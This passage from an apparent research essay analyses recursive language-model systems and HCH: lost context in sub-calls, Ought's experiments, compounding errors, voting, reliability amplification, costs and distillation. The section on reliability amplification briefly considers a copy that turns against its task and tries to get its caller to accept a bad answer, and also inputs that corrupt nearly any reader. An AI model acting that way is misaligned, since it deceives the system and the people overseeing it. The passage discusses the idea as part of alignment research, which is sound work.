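The proof assumes that the right answer to a sub-question depends only on the sub-question. This is true of square(2), but not of "Which hotel is the best value?" when one of the guests uses a wheelchair and the question doesn't mention it. Isolating a sub-call from its caller's context can remove misleading information, but it also removes any necessary information that the question omits. In these experiments every question was complete, because the models learned from perfect examples how to split expressions. The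 experiments are therefore strong evidence about problems that divide into self-contained parts, but weak evidence about large models that write their own questions for open-ended tasks.

The experiments also don't show that repeating the root problem is a mistake, because they compare isolated contexts with a single shared one. Testing a third model with isolated contexts that each include a copy of the original expression would help show whether the copies bring back the shortcuts.

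### Ought's experiments on people

Before language models could do much with sub-calls, researchers disagreed about whether people could work under this kind of isolation. Ought studied the question under the name "factored cognition", the idea that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into self-contained parts, each of which someone can solve without knowing what it is for. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists the tools and experiments from this work, including Mosaic, a prototype web app for splitting questions recursively, with pointers.

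Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reports that the team had only done informal experiments in which a single person used Mosaic. These gave little evidence about lost context, because someone who splits a question and then answers all the parts remembers the whole question throughout. The team therefore planned a cheap test with about five people, in which a manager would hand out the parts, to see how much harder the work became when the participants were truly isolated from one another.

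By December the team had also started Relay. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes it as a short exploratory project to see how people split up work when they don't have to use a tree of questions and answers. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem with a mathematical core, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to a new player.

Ought recruited 103 programmers, who started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per problem, while Ought estimated that one player working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes. Ought concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players was "probably" less efficient, though it looks much less efficient on these figures. The time was unevenly spread, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. The players were also new to this way of working, and Ought ran no controlled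 comparison with people working alone.

Relay isn't a good model of context lost in a tree, because players could read everything their predecessors had written but didn't have enough time to do so. One player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when the notes named a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This is some evidence that people can work without the wider context if someone has already found a good way to split the problem.

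In 2019 Ought moved on to experiments with Mosaic in which each person saw only one sub-task of the tree, which is much closer to HCH. Supporters of the approach thought that solving hard textbook exercises this way would take much larger trees, along with ways to automate common steps and reuse earlier answers. If they are right, a failure in a small experiment is only weak evidence against HCH, but this also makes the idea difficult to test.

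### Is HCH incapable or only inefficient?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues from his experience in and around organisations trying to grow that HCH would fail for much the same reasons as bureaucracies. He thinks the main problem is information, because no boss can write instructions that cover every case or find the time to settle each doubtful one. In software, he says, a manager can explain the whole problem in reasonable detail, without splitting it, and the programmers may still solve the wrong problem. Many people instead blame selfish employees for the failures of bureaucracies. HCH would remove that cause because every node is a copy of the same well-meaning person, but on Wentworth's account the information problem would remain.

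Wentworth argues that good ways of dividing a problem into parts that need little from one another are scarce. Sceptics accept that people have found some, such as production lines. But they argue that a tree of calls has to find a new division for every hard sub-problem, and that one sub-problem nobody can divide well may be enough to spoil the result.

A defender of HCH replied that for a capable and cautious Hugh, this mostly shows that HCH would be inefficient rather than incapable. With unlimited copies, Hugh doesn't need to rely on any one way of splitting the question. He could forward it word for word to many teams with different approaches, and have other teams criticise their work. Copies could use pointers to check with their parents whenever a question was unclear. More than 99% of the labour could go into this kind of checking.

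Wentworth answered that extra labour can't fill some of the gaps. If the top question doesn't convey what Hugh wants, only Hugh could notice. If he can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake, he probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either. He also has to know which checks to ask for, and watching the tree at work wouldn't show him which questions were missing.

The argument about the top question is weaker for HCH than for a company. Every copy starts with what Hugh knew before the question arrived, including what he cares about, while a new employee knows little of what the boss knows. A fresh language-model instance is closer to the new employee, because it has the same training as its parent but nothing that the user told the parent. The argument about expertise is stronger for HCH, because a copy of Hugh is no better at recognising experts than Hugh is.

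Another critic of Wentworth's position thought he was underrating selfishness. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organisations to their members' conflicting interests, and most of that inefficiency disappears from their models if everyone wants the same thing. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who were broadly on the same side and still had plenty of coordination problems.

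Someone else in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do. Eventually they agreed that each would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. This saved a lot of time, because nobody could easily judge how much an outing mattered to someone else. The critic accepted that such information takes a lot of work to gather, but didn't see this as a serious problem for a tree with unlimited free labour.

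No real system can check its work as elaborately as HCH can. A defender of HCH conceded that the same defense is harder to make for iterated amplification, which has less room for checking. A self-calling system capped at four or five agents has even less, so a loss of context that would only slow HCH down could make such a system give the wrong answer.

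## Errors that build up as answers are combined

A sub-call can give a wrong answer even when its caller has passed on everything it needs, and the caller then builds on that answer. A deeper tree has more nodes that can go wrong, so depth helps only if the extra work improves the final answer more than the added mistakes harm it. That depends mostly on how many mistakes callers correct as they combine answers, and on whether copies of one model make the same mistakes.

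### If every node has to be right

In the simplest model, the root's answer is right only if every node is right, and each node is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The root's answer in a tree with *N* nodes is then right with probability *p*^*N*.

Suppose *p* is 0.99 and each node makes three sub-calls. At depth 1 the tree has four nodes and succeeds 96% of the time, falling to 88% at depth 2 and 67% at depth 3. At depth 5 there are 364 nodes, and the tree succeeds only 2.6% of the time. For a 90% chance of success at that depth, each node could make only about one mistake in 3,500 questions. More sub-calls per node also lower the success rate. With ten per node, a tree of depth 2 has 111 nodes and succeeds 33% of the time.

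Voting is the obvious remedy. Suppose three copies do each node's work and the program keeps the answer that at least two of them give. A node now fails only if two or three copies are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

At depth 5 the tree's chance of success rises from 2.6% to about 90%, for three times as many calls.

The factor of three holds only if the three copies of a node work from the same sub-answers. If each copy writes its own three sub-questions, and three more copies answer each of those, every level has nine times as many calls as the one above it. A depth-5 tree would then need 199,290 calls instead of 1,092. To avoid this, the copies also have to vote on how to split a question before the parts are answered. Agreeing on a split is easy when it follows a fixed rule, but hard when the three copies propose different reasonable splits.

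Majority voting helps when each voter is right more often than not, which is true of the single nodes here but not of the whole depth-5 tree. Running the whole tree three times and voting on the final answers would be useless, because at least two of the three trees would be right only 0.2% of the time.

The number of votes per node has to grow with depth, though slowly. At depth 10 the tree has 88,573 nodes. The chance that all of them are correct is almost zero with three votes, 42% with five and 97% with seven.

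### Mistakes that callers repair

The simple model is too pessimistic about callers, which sometimes notice that an answer makes no sense and ask again. Let *c* be the share of wrong answers that a caller notices and repairs, and let *q*_*d* be the chance that a node with *d* levels below it returns a right answer. Then *q*₀ = *p*, and with three sub-calls per node

*q*_(*d*+1) = *p* × [*q*_*d* + *c*(1 − *q*_*d*)]³.

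| Depth | Nodes | No checking | Majority of three at every node | Callers repair half of wrong answers | Callers repair nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 98% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 99.6% | 95% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | 98.8% | 92% | 98.6% |
| 5 | 364 | 2.6% | 90% | 82% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 88,573 | About 0 | About 0 | 40% | 98.6% |

The last column barely changes with depth. A wrong answer from the bottom reaches the root only if every caller on the way misses it. Each extra level triples the number of nodes that can make mistakes, but it also gives callers one more chance to repair them. If callers repair more than two thirds of wrong answers, extra levels add almost nothing to the failure rate. For a node with *b* sub-calls the threshold is 1 − 1/*b*, so a node that makes ten sub-calls has to repair more than 90%. Most of the remaining 1.4% comes from the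 root's own mistakes, which no caller can repair.

These calculations optimistically assume that callers never reject a right answer. There is also no good measurement of *c* for trees of language models, and the closest figures come from single coding agents. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* analysed eight leading models and found similar numbers of errors in tasks the agents passed (2.09 per task) and tasks they failed (2.71). The agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in the tasks they passed and 73.5% in those they failed, which leaves about 0.1 unrepaired errors per passed task and 0.7 per failed one.

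Both recovery rates are above the two-thirds threshold, but they probably overstate how often a tree would recover from errors. Snorkel AI's categories include errors that the computer reports at once, such as a command that doesn't exist, but a sub-call that returns the wrong hotel produces no error message. The comparison is also partly circular, because an agent that fails to recover from a serious error will usually fail the task. Snorkel AI, a company that sells services to AI developers, used a language model to label the errors.

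Callers can repair very little when the task is summarising. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, and so on until one was left. If a passage summary mixes up two characters, its caller receives the mistake as fact and may not have the passage to check it against. The researchers reported that about 5% of the finished book summaries matched the average quality of human-written ones. That figure reflects both the mistakes made at every level and the general difficulty of summarising a novel.

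### Mistakes that don't matter

Some wrong answers don't affect the result. In the 15-node tree for the three-variable formula, the *x* = true branch returns "true", which is enough for the root to return "true" whatever the seven nodes in the other branch return. Two of the bottom nodes in the *x* = true branch don't matter either, so the root will be right if six particular nodes are right. With *p* = 0.99, that happens at least 94% of the time, compared with 86% if all 15 had to be right. A false formula tolerates fewer errors, because the root needs both branches to return "false".

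Counting also tolerates some errors. In one OOLONG run, Qwen3-Coder had to find which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions. A tree with one node per question and a 1% error rate at each node would almost never label every question correctly. But it would mislabel only about 32, which would change the answer only if the two categories were nearly tied. In the actual run, the code for the final count covered at most 1,000 of the questions, and the answer was still right. Errors matter more in OOLONG-Pairs, where one wrong label can add or remove a user and, with that user, more than a hundred pairs.

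### A million steps without an error

The most impressive evidence for voting comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves. Language models working alone manage five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but almost always fail with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

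A separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, chose each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions, which the program passed to the next call.

For each move the program kept collecting answers until one of them led every other by *k* votes. If a copy gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

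1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Short responses were wrong about one time in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of two votes gives about one failure per million moves, so the chance of completing a million moves without a failure is 35%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which gives about one failure per billion moves and raises that chance to 99.9%.

Several features of the puzzle make this work. The prompt already contained the strategy, so no call had to work out how to solve the puzzle. A single move is easy enough that the right answer is far more likely than any particular wrong one. Right answers are identical, so the program can count votes by comparing text. Each call needs only the positions and the last move, so every question includes all the information needed to answer it.

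Voting would work poorly with larger steps. If each call made 100 moves with a 1% chance of a mistake on each, only 37% of calls would get all 100 right. At 1,000 moves per call, hardly any would, and it would take a very long time to get matching right answers. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected number of calls grows exponentially with the number of moves in each one.

Voting also required the calls to make different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1-mini answered each one twice and never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded any response that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and asked again. They had earlier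 tried repairing badly formatted answers, but this left more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Badly formatted answers often meant that the model was confused about the move itself.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi. An RLM would probably just write that program. They used the puzzle to test whether a long chain of calls can be reliable, and their result is strong evidence that it can. The result is weak evidence about deep recursion, because one program starts all million calls in sequence and no call delegates anything. Their preliminary experiment on multiplying long numbers was closer to HCH. Some calls split a problem into two simpler ones, which other calls could split again, and further calls voted on the best split. Meyerson and colleagues describe the results as promising and leave a fuller test to future work.

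### Mistakes that copies share

Voting can't remove a mistake that every copy makes. Suppose every copy would give the same wrong answer to a tenth of the 1% of questions a node gets wrong. At depth 5, majority voting brings the chance of success to 64%, instead of the 90% it would reach if the copies' mistakes were independent, and more votes can't raise it above 69%.

Lost context easily produces this kind of mistake. In the hotel example, the child asked for good value and never mentioned the wheelchair. Three copies of the grandchild would all get the same incomplete question and would probably all recommend Hotel A, and the unanimous vote would make the recommendation look safer than it was. It would be better to have several copies write the question, or check it against the user's request, than to collect more answers to a badly written question.

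Copies of one language model have the same training and receive the same question, so they may make similar mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt for each voter, or using different models for different roles. Either should make the mistakes less alike, though models trained on similar text may still reproduce the same misconceptions.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano worked on the same problem for HCH and iterated amplification. If a weak agent makes a bad decision 1% of the time, and the amplified system combines ten of its decisions that all have to be good, the result will be bad about 10% of the time. Repeating this quickly makes even a very reliable agent unreliable. If the agent initially fails once in a million decisions, then after six rounds each answer depends on a million decisions, and 63% of answers are bad.

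Christiano uses the term *reliability amplification* for combining several copies of an agent that usually works into something more reliable. The textbook method is to compute everything three times and take a majority vote, which turns a failure rate of *f* into roughly 3*f*². If the next round combines ten of these voted decisions, it fails about 30*f*² of the time, which is less than *f* whenever *f* is below about 3%. So an agent that starts with a 1% failure rate would become more reliable with every round, as long as the copies fail independently.

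The textbook method counts identical answers, which works poorly for HCH because two good answers to an open question are rarely identical. Christiano's version instead uses approval voting, in which copies judge whether a proposed answer is acceptable. Similarly, in the multiplication experiment, some calls vote on candidates that others have proposed. Both methods depend on copies being better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. That is plausible for a proof but less so for choosing the right expert, where Wentworth doubts that a copy of Hugh would judge any better than Hugh.

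Christiano was also less worried about wrong sums than about a copy that stops trying to help. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that he might feel an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million, and asks how to build a group that would want this on only one day in a billion. He thinks this is probably possible, because a large group of mostly corrigible copies is very unlikely to contain more than one bad copy. If three copies had such urges independently, two would have them on the same day about three days in a trillion. The simple model, in which one bad node makes the whole tree's answer bad, fits this danger better than it fits honest mistakes, because a copy with bad intentions would try to make its caller accept its answer.

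The argument stops working when the situation itself causes copies to fail, for example when a node receives a text that would corrupt almost any reader. If each copy has a 60% chance of failing on some input, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, so voting makes failure slightly more likely. Christiano treats making such inputs rarer or harder to find as a separate problem, called *security amplification*. Reliability amplification helps only with failures that affect copies separately.

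This assumption is especially doubtful in iterated amplification. After distillation, the copies are instances of one trained model, so they share its parameters and any flaw left by training. Voting among them removes the randomness in their answers but keeps the flaw. Voting among several separately trained models would do better, provided that they didn't all learn the flaw from the same amplified team.

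### Errors in recursive language models

RLMs have none of the advantages of the Hanoi puzzle. The model has to work out how to split the task, the steps are large, and a correct answer can take many forms. The mistakes researchers have seen also often come from running the system rather than from answering the question.

Zhang and colleagues think Qwen3-Coder's average score falls at higher depth limits because its syntax errors spread once sub-calls write code, but they did not test this directly. They report that its runs contained "significantly more" syntax errors than GPT-5's, even among runs that ended in the right answer. Those counts come only from runs at limit 1, so they cover only the root's errors. One could test the explanation directly by recording each node's syntax errors at limits 2 and 3 and checking whether the root does worse when a node below it has made one. It would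 be even better to have a stronger model write the code for the lower nodes and see whether Qwen3-Coder's losses disappear.

A syntax error is also among the easier mistakes to repair, because Python reports it immediately and the node can fix its code on the next turn. This is presumably how so many runs with errors still ended well. In the OOLONG run that counted categories, Qwen3-Coder's code sent questions to sub-calls in batches of 30 and, if a batch caused an error, retried that batch one question at a time. But the code did not handle badly worded replies. It looked for the exact names of the categories, so if a sub-call wrote "number" instead of "numeric value", the question would count for neither category and no error would appear.

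Zhang and colleagues report how often a different mistake occurs. An RLM ends its run by putting its answer in one marker, or the name of the variable that contains the answer in another. To collect examples for training a smaller model, they ran Qwen3-Coder on 750 tasks from another benchmark, LongBenchPro. They removed runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072 of 2,250. Qwen3-Coder misused the marker for direct answers in 16% of turns and the marker for variables in 13%. A simple program could fix many of these mistakes, and the smaller model learned much better from the fixed examples.

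This sort of mistake can waste work that was otherwise fine. In the run that listed pairs of users, Qwen3-Coder tried to return its finished list with the variable marker, but this didn't end the run. The model then redid the job five times and gave a wrong answer. The sub-calls had worked, but the failure was at the root, where there was no caller above to correct it.

Wang found similar problems in other models. On one OOLONG question, with a depth limit of 1, Kimi K2 was supposed to reply with the word "Answer" and a number. After about twenty minutes, it instead returned Python code that set a variable to 5 and printed it. Wang doesn't say how many such failures occurred at either limit.

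On another OOLONG question, with a limit of 2, DeepSeek was asked whether one category was more common than another. It took 741.5 seconds and returned a long essay that labelled each item, added up the labels and compared the totals. Wang says the model kept starting new calls to check answers it already had, and blames the lack of a good stopping rule. The printed excerpt shows only one pass through the labels, so it is better evidence of the wrong format than of endless checking. The whole run produced 11,715 tokens, which leaves little room for repeated checks of a long list. Qwen3-Coder's five repeats are a clearer example, and they happened at limit 1, so re-checking doesn't require a second level.

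Depth could still make both problems worse, because every node with a Python session has to decide when it is finished and return its answer in the right form. A formatting mistake may do less harm inside the tree than at the top, because a caller that reads the reply "the answer is 5" as text would probably understand it. But a caller whose code expects a bare number would get an error or silently drop the reply.

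Discarding a malformed answer and asking again, as Meyerson and colleagues did, would catch much of this. Asking again took them little compute because each answer was one move. The same would be true at the bottom of an RLM's tree, but discarding the answer of a node near the root means repeating every call beneath it, unless the program has kept the variables from that node's session. In that case, the program could ask the node only to state its answer again.

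## What depth costs in money and time

Voting, asking again, and each level of recursion all take extra calls. If a system filled every level its depth limit allows, its cost would grow so fast that even a limit of 3 would be impractical for most uses. The measured costs of RLMs have grown much more slowly.

### The cost of a full tree

In the earlier example of an RLM, every node above the bottom level runs for five turns and makes ten sub-calls. We also assume here that a node makes all its sub-calls in one turn, and that each model call costs one cent and takes five seconds.

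| Depth limit | Model calls | Cost | Time if calls run one after another | Time if sub-calls run in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | $0.15 | 75 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 155 | $1.55 | 13 minutes | 55 seconds |
| 3 | 1,555 | $15.55 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 80 seconds |

Each level of recursion multiplies the cost by about ten. If the calls run in parallel, each level adds only 25 seconds, because a caller waits only for its slowest branch.

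Assuming a fixed price per call overstates the cost of depth when the task is to read a long text and each level cuts it into smaller pieces. With ten sub-calls per node, a document of a million tokens reaches the bottom level as 10 pieces of 100,000 tokens at limit 1, or as 1,000 pieces of 1,000 tokens at limit 3. The bottom level reads the same million tokens of text either way, but it repeats the fixed part of each call, such as the instructions, for every piece. At 1,000 tokens per call, this adds 10,000 tokens at limit 1 and a million at limit 3, so the bottom level's total roughly doubles. Extra levels are therefore fairly cheap until the pieces get about as short as the instructions.

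Depth can also save computation. A standard language model compares each token it writes with every token in its active context, so Yang and colleagues point out that each token takes less computation when the context is short. Writing a Go search of 16,356 tokens as one sequence takes about 134 million comparisons, while writing the same number of tokens in contexts of at most 54 tokens takes fewer than a million. However, the recursive model may have to write more tokens in total, and a customer who pays by the token doesn't automatically get the saving.

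### What the runs actually cost

Zhang and colleagues give the average price per question for each of their depth limits, based on what the model providers charge:

| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5**, plain model | $0.13 | – | $0.14 | $0.16 |
| Limit 0 | $0.18 | $0.44 | $0.37 | $0.69 |
| Limit 1 | $0.11 | $0.99 | $0.43 | $0.33 |
| Limit 2 | $0.15 | $0.55 | $1.10 | $0.33 |
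| Limit 3 | $0.15 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $0.39 |
| **Qwen3-Coder**, plain model | $0.13 | – | $0.06 | $0.05 |
| Limit 0 | $0.18 | $0.82 | $0.32 | $1.77 |
| Limit 1 | $0.92 | $0.84 | $0.61 | $1.02 |
| Limit 2 | $1.88 | $1.05 | $1.03 | $1.61 |
| Limit 3 | $1.65 | $1.10 | $0.80 | $1.67 |

Cost did not rise close to tenfold per level on any task. The steepest rise above limit 1 was for GPT-5 on OOLONG, where the average cost went from $0.43 to $1.10. On OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 gained most from depth, raising the limit from 1 to 3 added six cents per question. Qwen3-Coder's average cost over the four tasks rose from $0.85 at limit 1 to $1.39 at limit 2, then fell slightly to $1.31, and its overall performance did not improve.

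The main reason is probably that a depth limit allows deeper calls but doesn't require them. At limits of 2 and above, the instructions include a warning that calling another RLM is slower and more expensive than calling a plain model. A model that follows this warning may rarely start an RLM, so its runs would cost about as much as they do at limit 1. Runs may also cost more without going any deeper, because limit 1 already allows any number of sub-calls. Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls on the OOLONG questions it got right at limit 1.

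On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5's runs became $0.44 cheaper when the limit rose from 1 to 2. That drop is nearly four times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance, so it probably wasn't luck. One possible reason is that a plain model has to read everything its caller sends, while an RLM can search the text with code and read only the promising parts. Reading less can save a lot on this task, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents for one question would cost between $1.50 and $2.75. But the root's instructions also changed at limit 2, and that could have lowered the cost by itself.

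### A few runaway runs

The $1.10 average cost on OOLONG has a standard deviation of $3.25. With 50 questions, two runs at about $17 and 48 at about $0.44 would produce both numbers. If something like this happened, a typical run at limit 2 cost the same as at limit 1, and two questions more than doubled the average. The individual costs could have followed a different pattern, but a standard deviation three times the average nearly always means that a few runs were far more expensive than the rest.

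The fall back to $0.51 at limit 3 is uncertain because the paper's table also gives the same average and standard deviation, $0.51 and $0.54, for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus at limit 3. The match could be a coincidence or a copying mistake in one of the two entries.

Zhang and colleagues found that, for limits 0 and 1, the median RLM run was cheaper than the plain model's median run, but the average was higher because of a few long runs in which the RLM struggled to find an answer. Anyone planning a budget therefore needs to know the cost of the most expensive runs as well as the average.

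The run in which Qwen3-Coder found the pairs of users and then redid the job five times cost $1.12. The model's average on OOLONG-Pairs at limit 1 was close to that, at $1.02, so this wasteful rechecking may be a normal part of its cost.

### Slower runs with fewer tokens

In Wang's needle-retrieval tests, plain DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per question. As an RLM, it took 89.3 seconds at a depth limit of 1 and 344.5 seconds at a limit of 2. Kimi K2 took up to 545.5 seconds per question at limit 2, or about three hours for 20 questions. Wang describes the growth as exponential, but three measurements are too few to establish that. DeepSeek's time rose by a factor of about 25 from the plain model to limit 1, and by a factor of less than four from limit 1 to limit 2.

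DeepSeek's average token use fell from 25,200 at limit 1 to 20,100 at limit 2, even though the model took nearly four times as long. This can happen in several ways.

The simplest explanation is that output tokens take longer than input tokens, because a model can read thousands of tokens at once but writes only one at a time. If DeepSeek writes 30 tokens per second, it could write about 2,700 tokens in 89.3 seconds and about 10,300 in 344.5 seconds. Both fit within the totals. A run at limit 2 that read less and wrote more could be slower and still use fewer tokens. It might also cost more, because providers usually charge more for output. Wang gives only combined totals for input and output, so this explanation remains a guess.

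Each call also adds delays that use no tokens. It has to travel to the provider, may wait in a queue, and may wait again before a retry if it fails. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, the RLM code made all its calls one after another. Wang used the same code, so the delays probably added up. When calls run this way, a hundred short calls can take much longer than one long call with the same number of tokens.

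Wang suggests that some runs crashed early because of formatting errors, while others got stuck in loops of small calls. Early crashes would explain the fall in tokens but not the extra time. Loops could explain the extra time, though they would also use tokens. Wang's clearest example, the 741.5-second OOLONG run, averaged about 16 tokens per second, a rate that one slow server could produce by writing a long essay without any loop.

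The token count may also have missed some calls made inside the lower RLMs, since Wang doesn't explain how the program counted tokens. A log of every call's start time, end time, input tokens and output tokens would distinguish between these explanations.

Running times at greater depth generalize less well than prices. Zhang and colleagues warn that their running times depend heavily on the machine, the provider's response time and whether calls run in parallel. Wang ran everything from one laptop through two providers' services, so the 344.5 seconds could be very different on another set-up.

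### Running calls in parallel

In the run with the pairs of users, Qwen3-Coder sent its eight batches to sub-calls one after another, which took 76.9 seconds, or almost ten seconds per batch. In parallel, the sub-calls would have taken about as long as the slowest one and cost the same. Zhang and colleagues say that sequential sub-calls account for most of the time in their slowest runs, and they expect parallel calls to remove much of the delay.

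Parallel calls can't remove every delay, because a call that needs another call's answer has to wait for it, and a parent can't finish before its children do. A run therefore takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. In a tree with five turns per node, each extra level adds five turns to that chain, even if the provider has unlimited computers.

Parallel calls can also cost more. The three-variable formula from the section on complexity has a full tree of 15 nodes. If the calls run one at a time and each node tries "true" first, only seven nodes, including the root, have to run to show that the formula is true. If all the calls run in parallel, all 15 nodes run, which costs about twice as much, but the answer takes the time of four nodes instead of seven.

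Ought lists the same choice, between lazy and eager evaluation, among the ways to save human labour. Lazy evaluation puts off each sub-task until the final answer needs it, while eager evaluation starts sub-tasks straight away, including some that may turn out to be unnecessary.

### Limiting calls instead of depth

Ought's recursive scheme limits the total number of calls, not the depth. A node sets how much of its budget each sub-call may use. Each sub-call returns the amount it used along with its result, and the system deducts only that amount.

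Suppose Hugh has 12 calls to spend on the question about laser eye surgery:

1. He lets A use up to five. A uses three, one for itself and one each for A1 and A2, so Hugh has nine left.
2. He lets B use up to four. B uses one, so he has eight left.
3. He lets C use up to four. C uses one, so he has seven left.

If the system had deducted everything he offered, Hugh would have had only three calls left for C. Reporting the unused amount matters even more in a deep tree, where every node must estimate how hard a question is before anyone has worked on it.

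This is harder when A, B and C run in parallel, because Hugh has to split the 12 calls among them at the start and can't reassign any that A leaves unused. Ought also considers a scheme in which sub-tasks stay open, so a parent can start one with a small budget and add more later.

Different limits stop different kinds of runaway:

| Limit | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of 2 | A chain of nodes that each forward the question unchanged | One node that makes 3,182 sub-calls |
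| Total of 100 calls | Both of these, once they have used 100 calls | A useless chain 100 calls long |
| 30 turns per node | A node that keeps checking its answer forever | Thousands of sub-calls in one turn |
| Ten minutes per run | Any run that is still going after ten minutes | Thousands of parallel calls within ten minutes |

A limit on calls controls the bill better than a limit on depth does. A budget in tokens or dollars controls it more directly, because one call might read 500 tokens and another 200,000. A depth limit restricts how many times work is handed down, which matters because each hand-off can lose context or add errors. Limits on depth and calls can also be combined, as in SAIGE, where Yuan and colleagues set a maximum depth and a maximum number of agents.

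Call budgets also suit the theory of HCH better than fixed depth limits do. Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach it. As a call budget grows, the tree can take whatever shape the question needs, while under a fixed depth limit extra computation can only widen the tree or increase the work done at each node.

### Paying for one level at a time

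Iterated amplification avoids most of the run-time computation by moving it into training. With ten sub-calls per node and five levels below the root, a full tree makes 111,111 calls for every question. In iterated amplification, each round needs only a coordinator and ten copies of the latest model, or 11 calls per training question. After five rounds, the trained model answers in one call, and its answer would match the full tree's if distillation lost nothing. Alternatively, the trainers could stop after four rounds and use a coordinator with ten copies of the model for each new question. They would then run one level of sub-calls per question, with the four lower levels compressed into the model.

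The training also costs something. Suppose each round uses 100,000 questions. Producing the answers takes 1.1 million calls. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the model trained on each answer about ten times, which adds a million passes. If a training pass costs about as much as a call, a round costs 2.1 million calls and five rounds cost 10.5 million. The table shows how many questions people would have to ask before this became cheaper than running the tree each time:

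| Levels | Calls per question in a full tree | Calls for training | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.1 million | 210,000 |
| 2 | 111 | 4.2 million | About 38,000 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 6.3 million | About 5,700 |
| 5 | 111,111 | 10.5 million | 95 |

Training costs grow in proportion to the number of levels, while the cost of running the tree grows tenfold with each added level. Distillation is therefore a poor investment for a shallow system with few users but an excellent one for a deep tree, if it works.

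These numbers are favourable to distillation in several ways. Real trees are far from full, so training would save less than the table shows. A round might also need many more questions. The toy tasks in *Supervising strong learners* took tens of millions of examples to learn even with correct answers in the training data, and amplification took modestly more training steps. With ten million questions per round, distillation would break even with the five-level tree after about 9,500 questions instead of 95. The training questions also have to cover all the sub-questions that might come up, whereas a tree at run time can start on an unfamiliar question immediately.

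Human labour would be the largest expense if Hugh coordinated every team himself. At fifteen minutes per question, five rounds of 100,000 questions would take him 125,000 hours. In the experiment, the researchers trained a second model to predict the coordinator's decisions, which required only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the coordinator per task. Their coordinator was a simple program rather than a person, and they expected realistic tasks to need many more queries.

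### The training of RLM-Qwen3-8B

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to act as an RLM and named the result RLM-Qwen3-8B. The training looks a little like a round of iterated amplification, because Qwen3-8B learned from runs in which Qwen3-Coder was the root and used several copies of Qwen3-8B as helpers. The researchers split each run into the root's turns and trained the model to write what Qwen3-Coder wrote at each turn, given the root's history up to that point.

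Training was cheap, taking 48 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The trained model scored a median of 28% higher than untrained Qwen3-8B in the same RLM set-up. It was also more than three times faster, because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes.

However, RLM-Qwen3-8B learned to coordinate the team, so it still opens a Python session, splits the text and pays for sub-calls on every question. In imitative amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls probably the most straightforward version of the method, the model instead learns to give the team's answer itself, so the next round doesn't pay for that team's sub-calls. The closest counterpart to RLM-Qwen3-8B in *Supervising strong learners* is the second model, which learned the coordinator's decisions.

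Repeating the procedure wouldn't add levels either. In a second round, Qwen3-Coder would lead helpers that had practised leading but not answering, so there is no reason to expect much better answers from them. The small model might come closer to Qwen3-Coder's skill as a root, but it would be learning from an existing larger model. In iterated amplification, the teacher improves each round because its helpers do.

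A real round would keep only the question and the team's final answer, train Qwen3-8B to produce that answer in one call, and use the trained model for the next team's sub-calls. This could work for short questions that need a lot of thought, but not for a whole BrowseComp-Plus prompt. Such a prompt has at least six million tokens, and Qwen3-8B had a window of about 32,000 in these experiments, so the model would need about 190 windows to read it once. Distillation could still improve each sub-call on prompts like this, but the system would have to search or split the text for every question.

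## Which tasks need deep recursion

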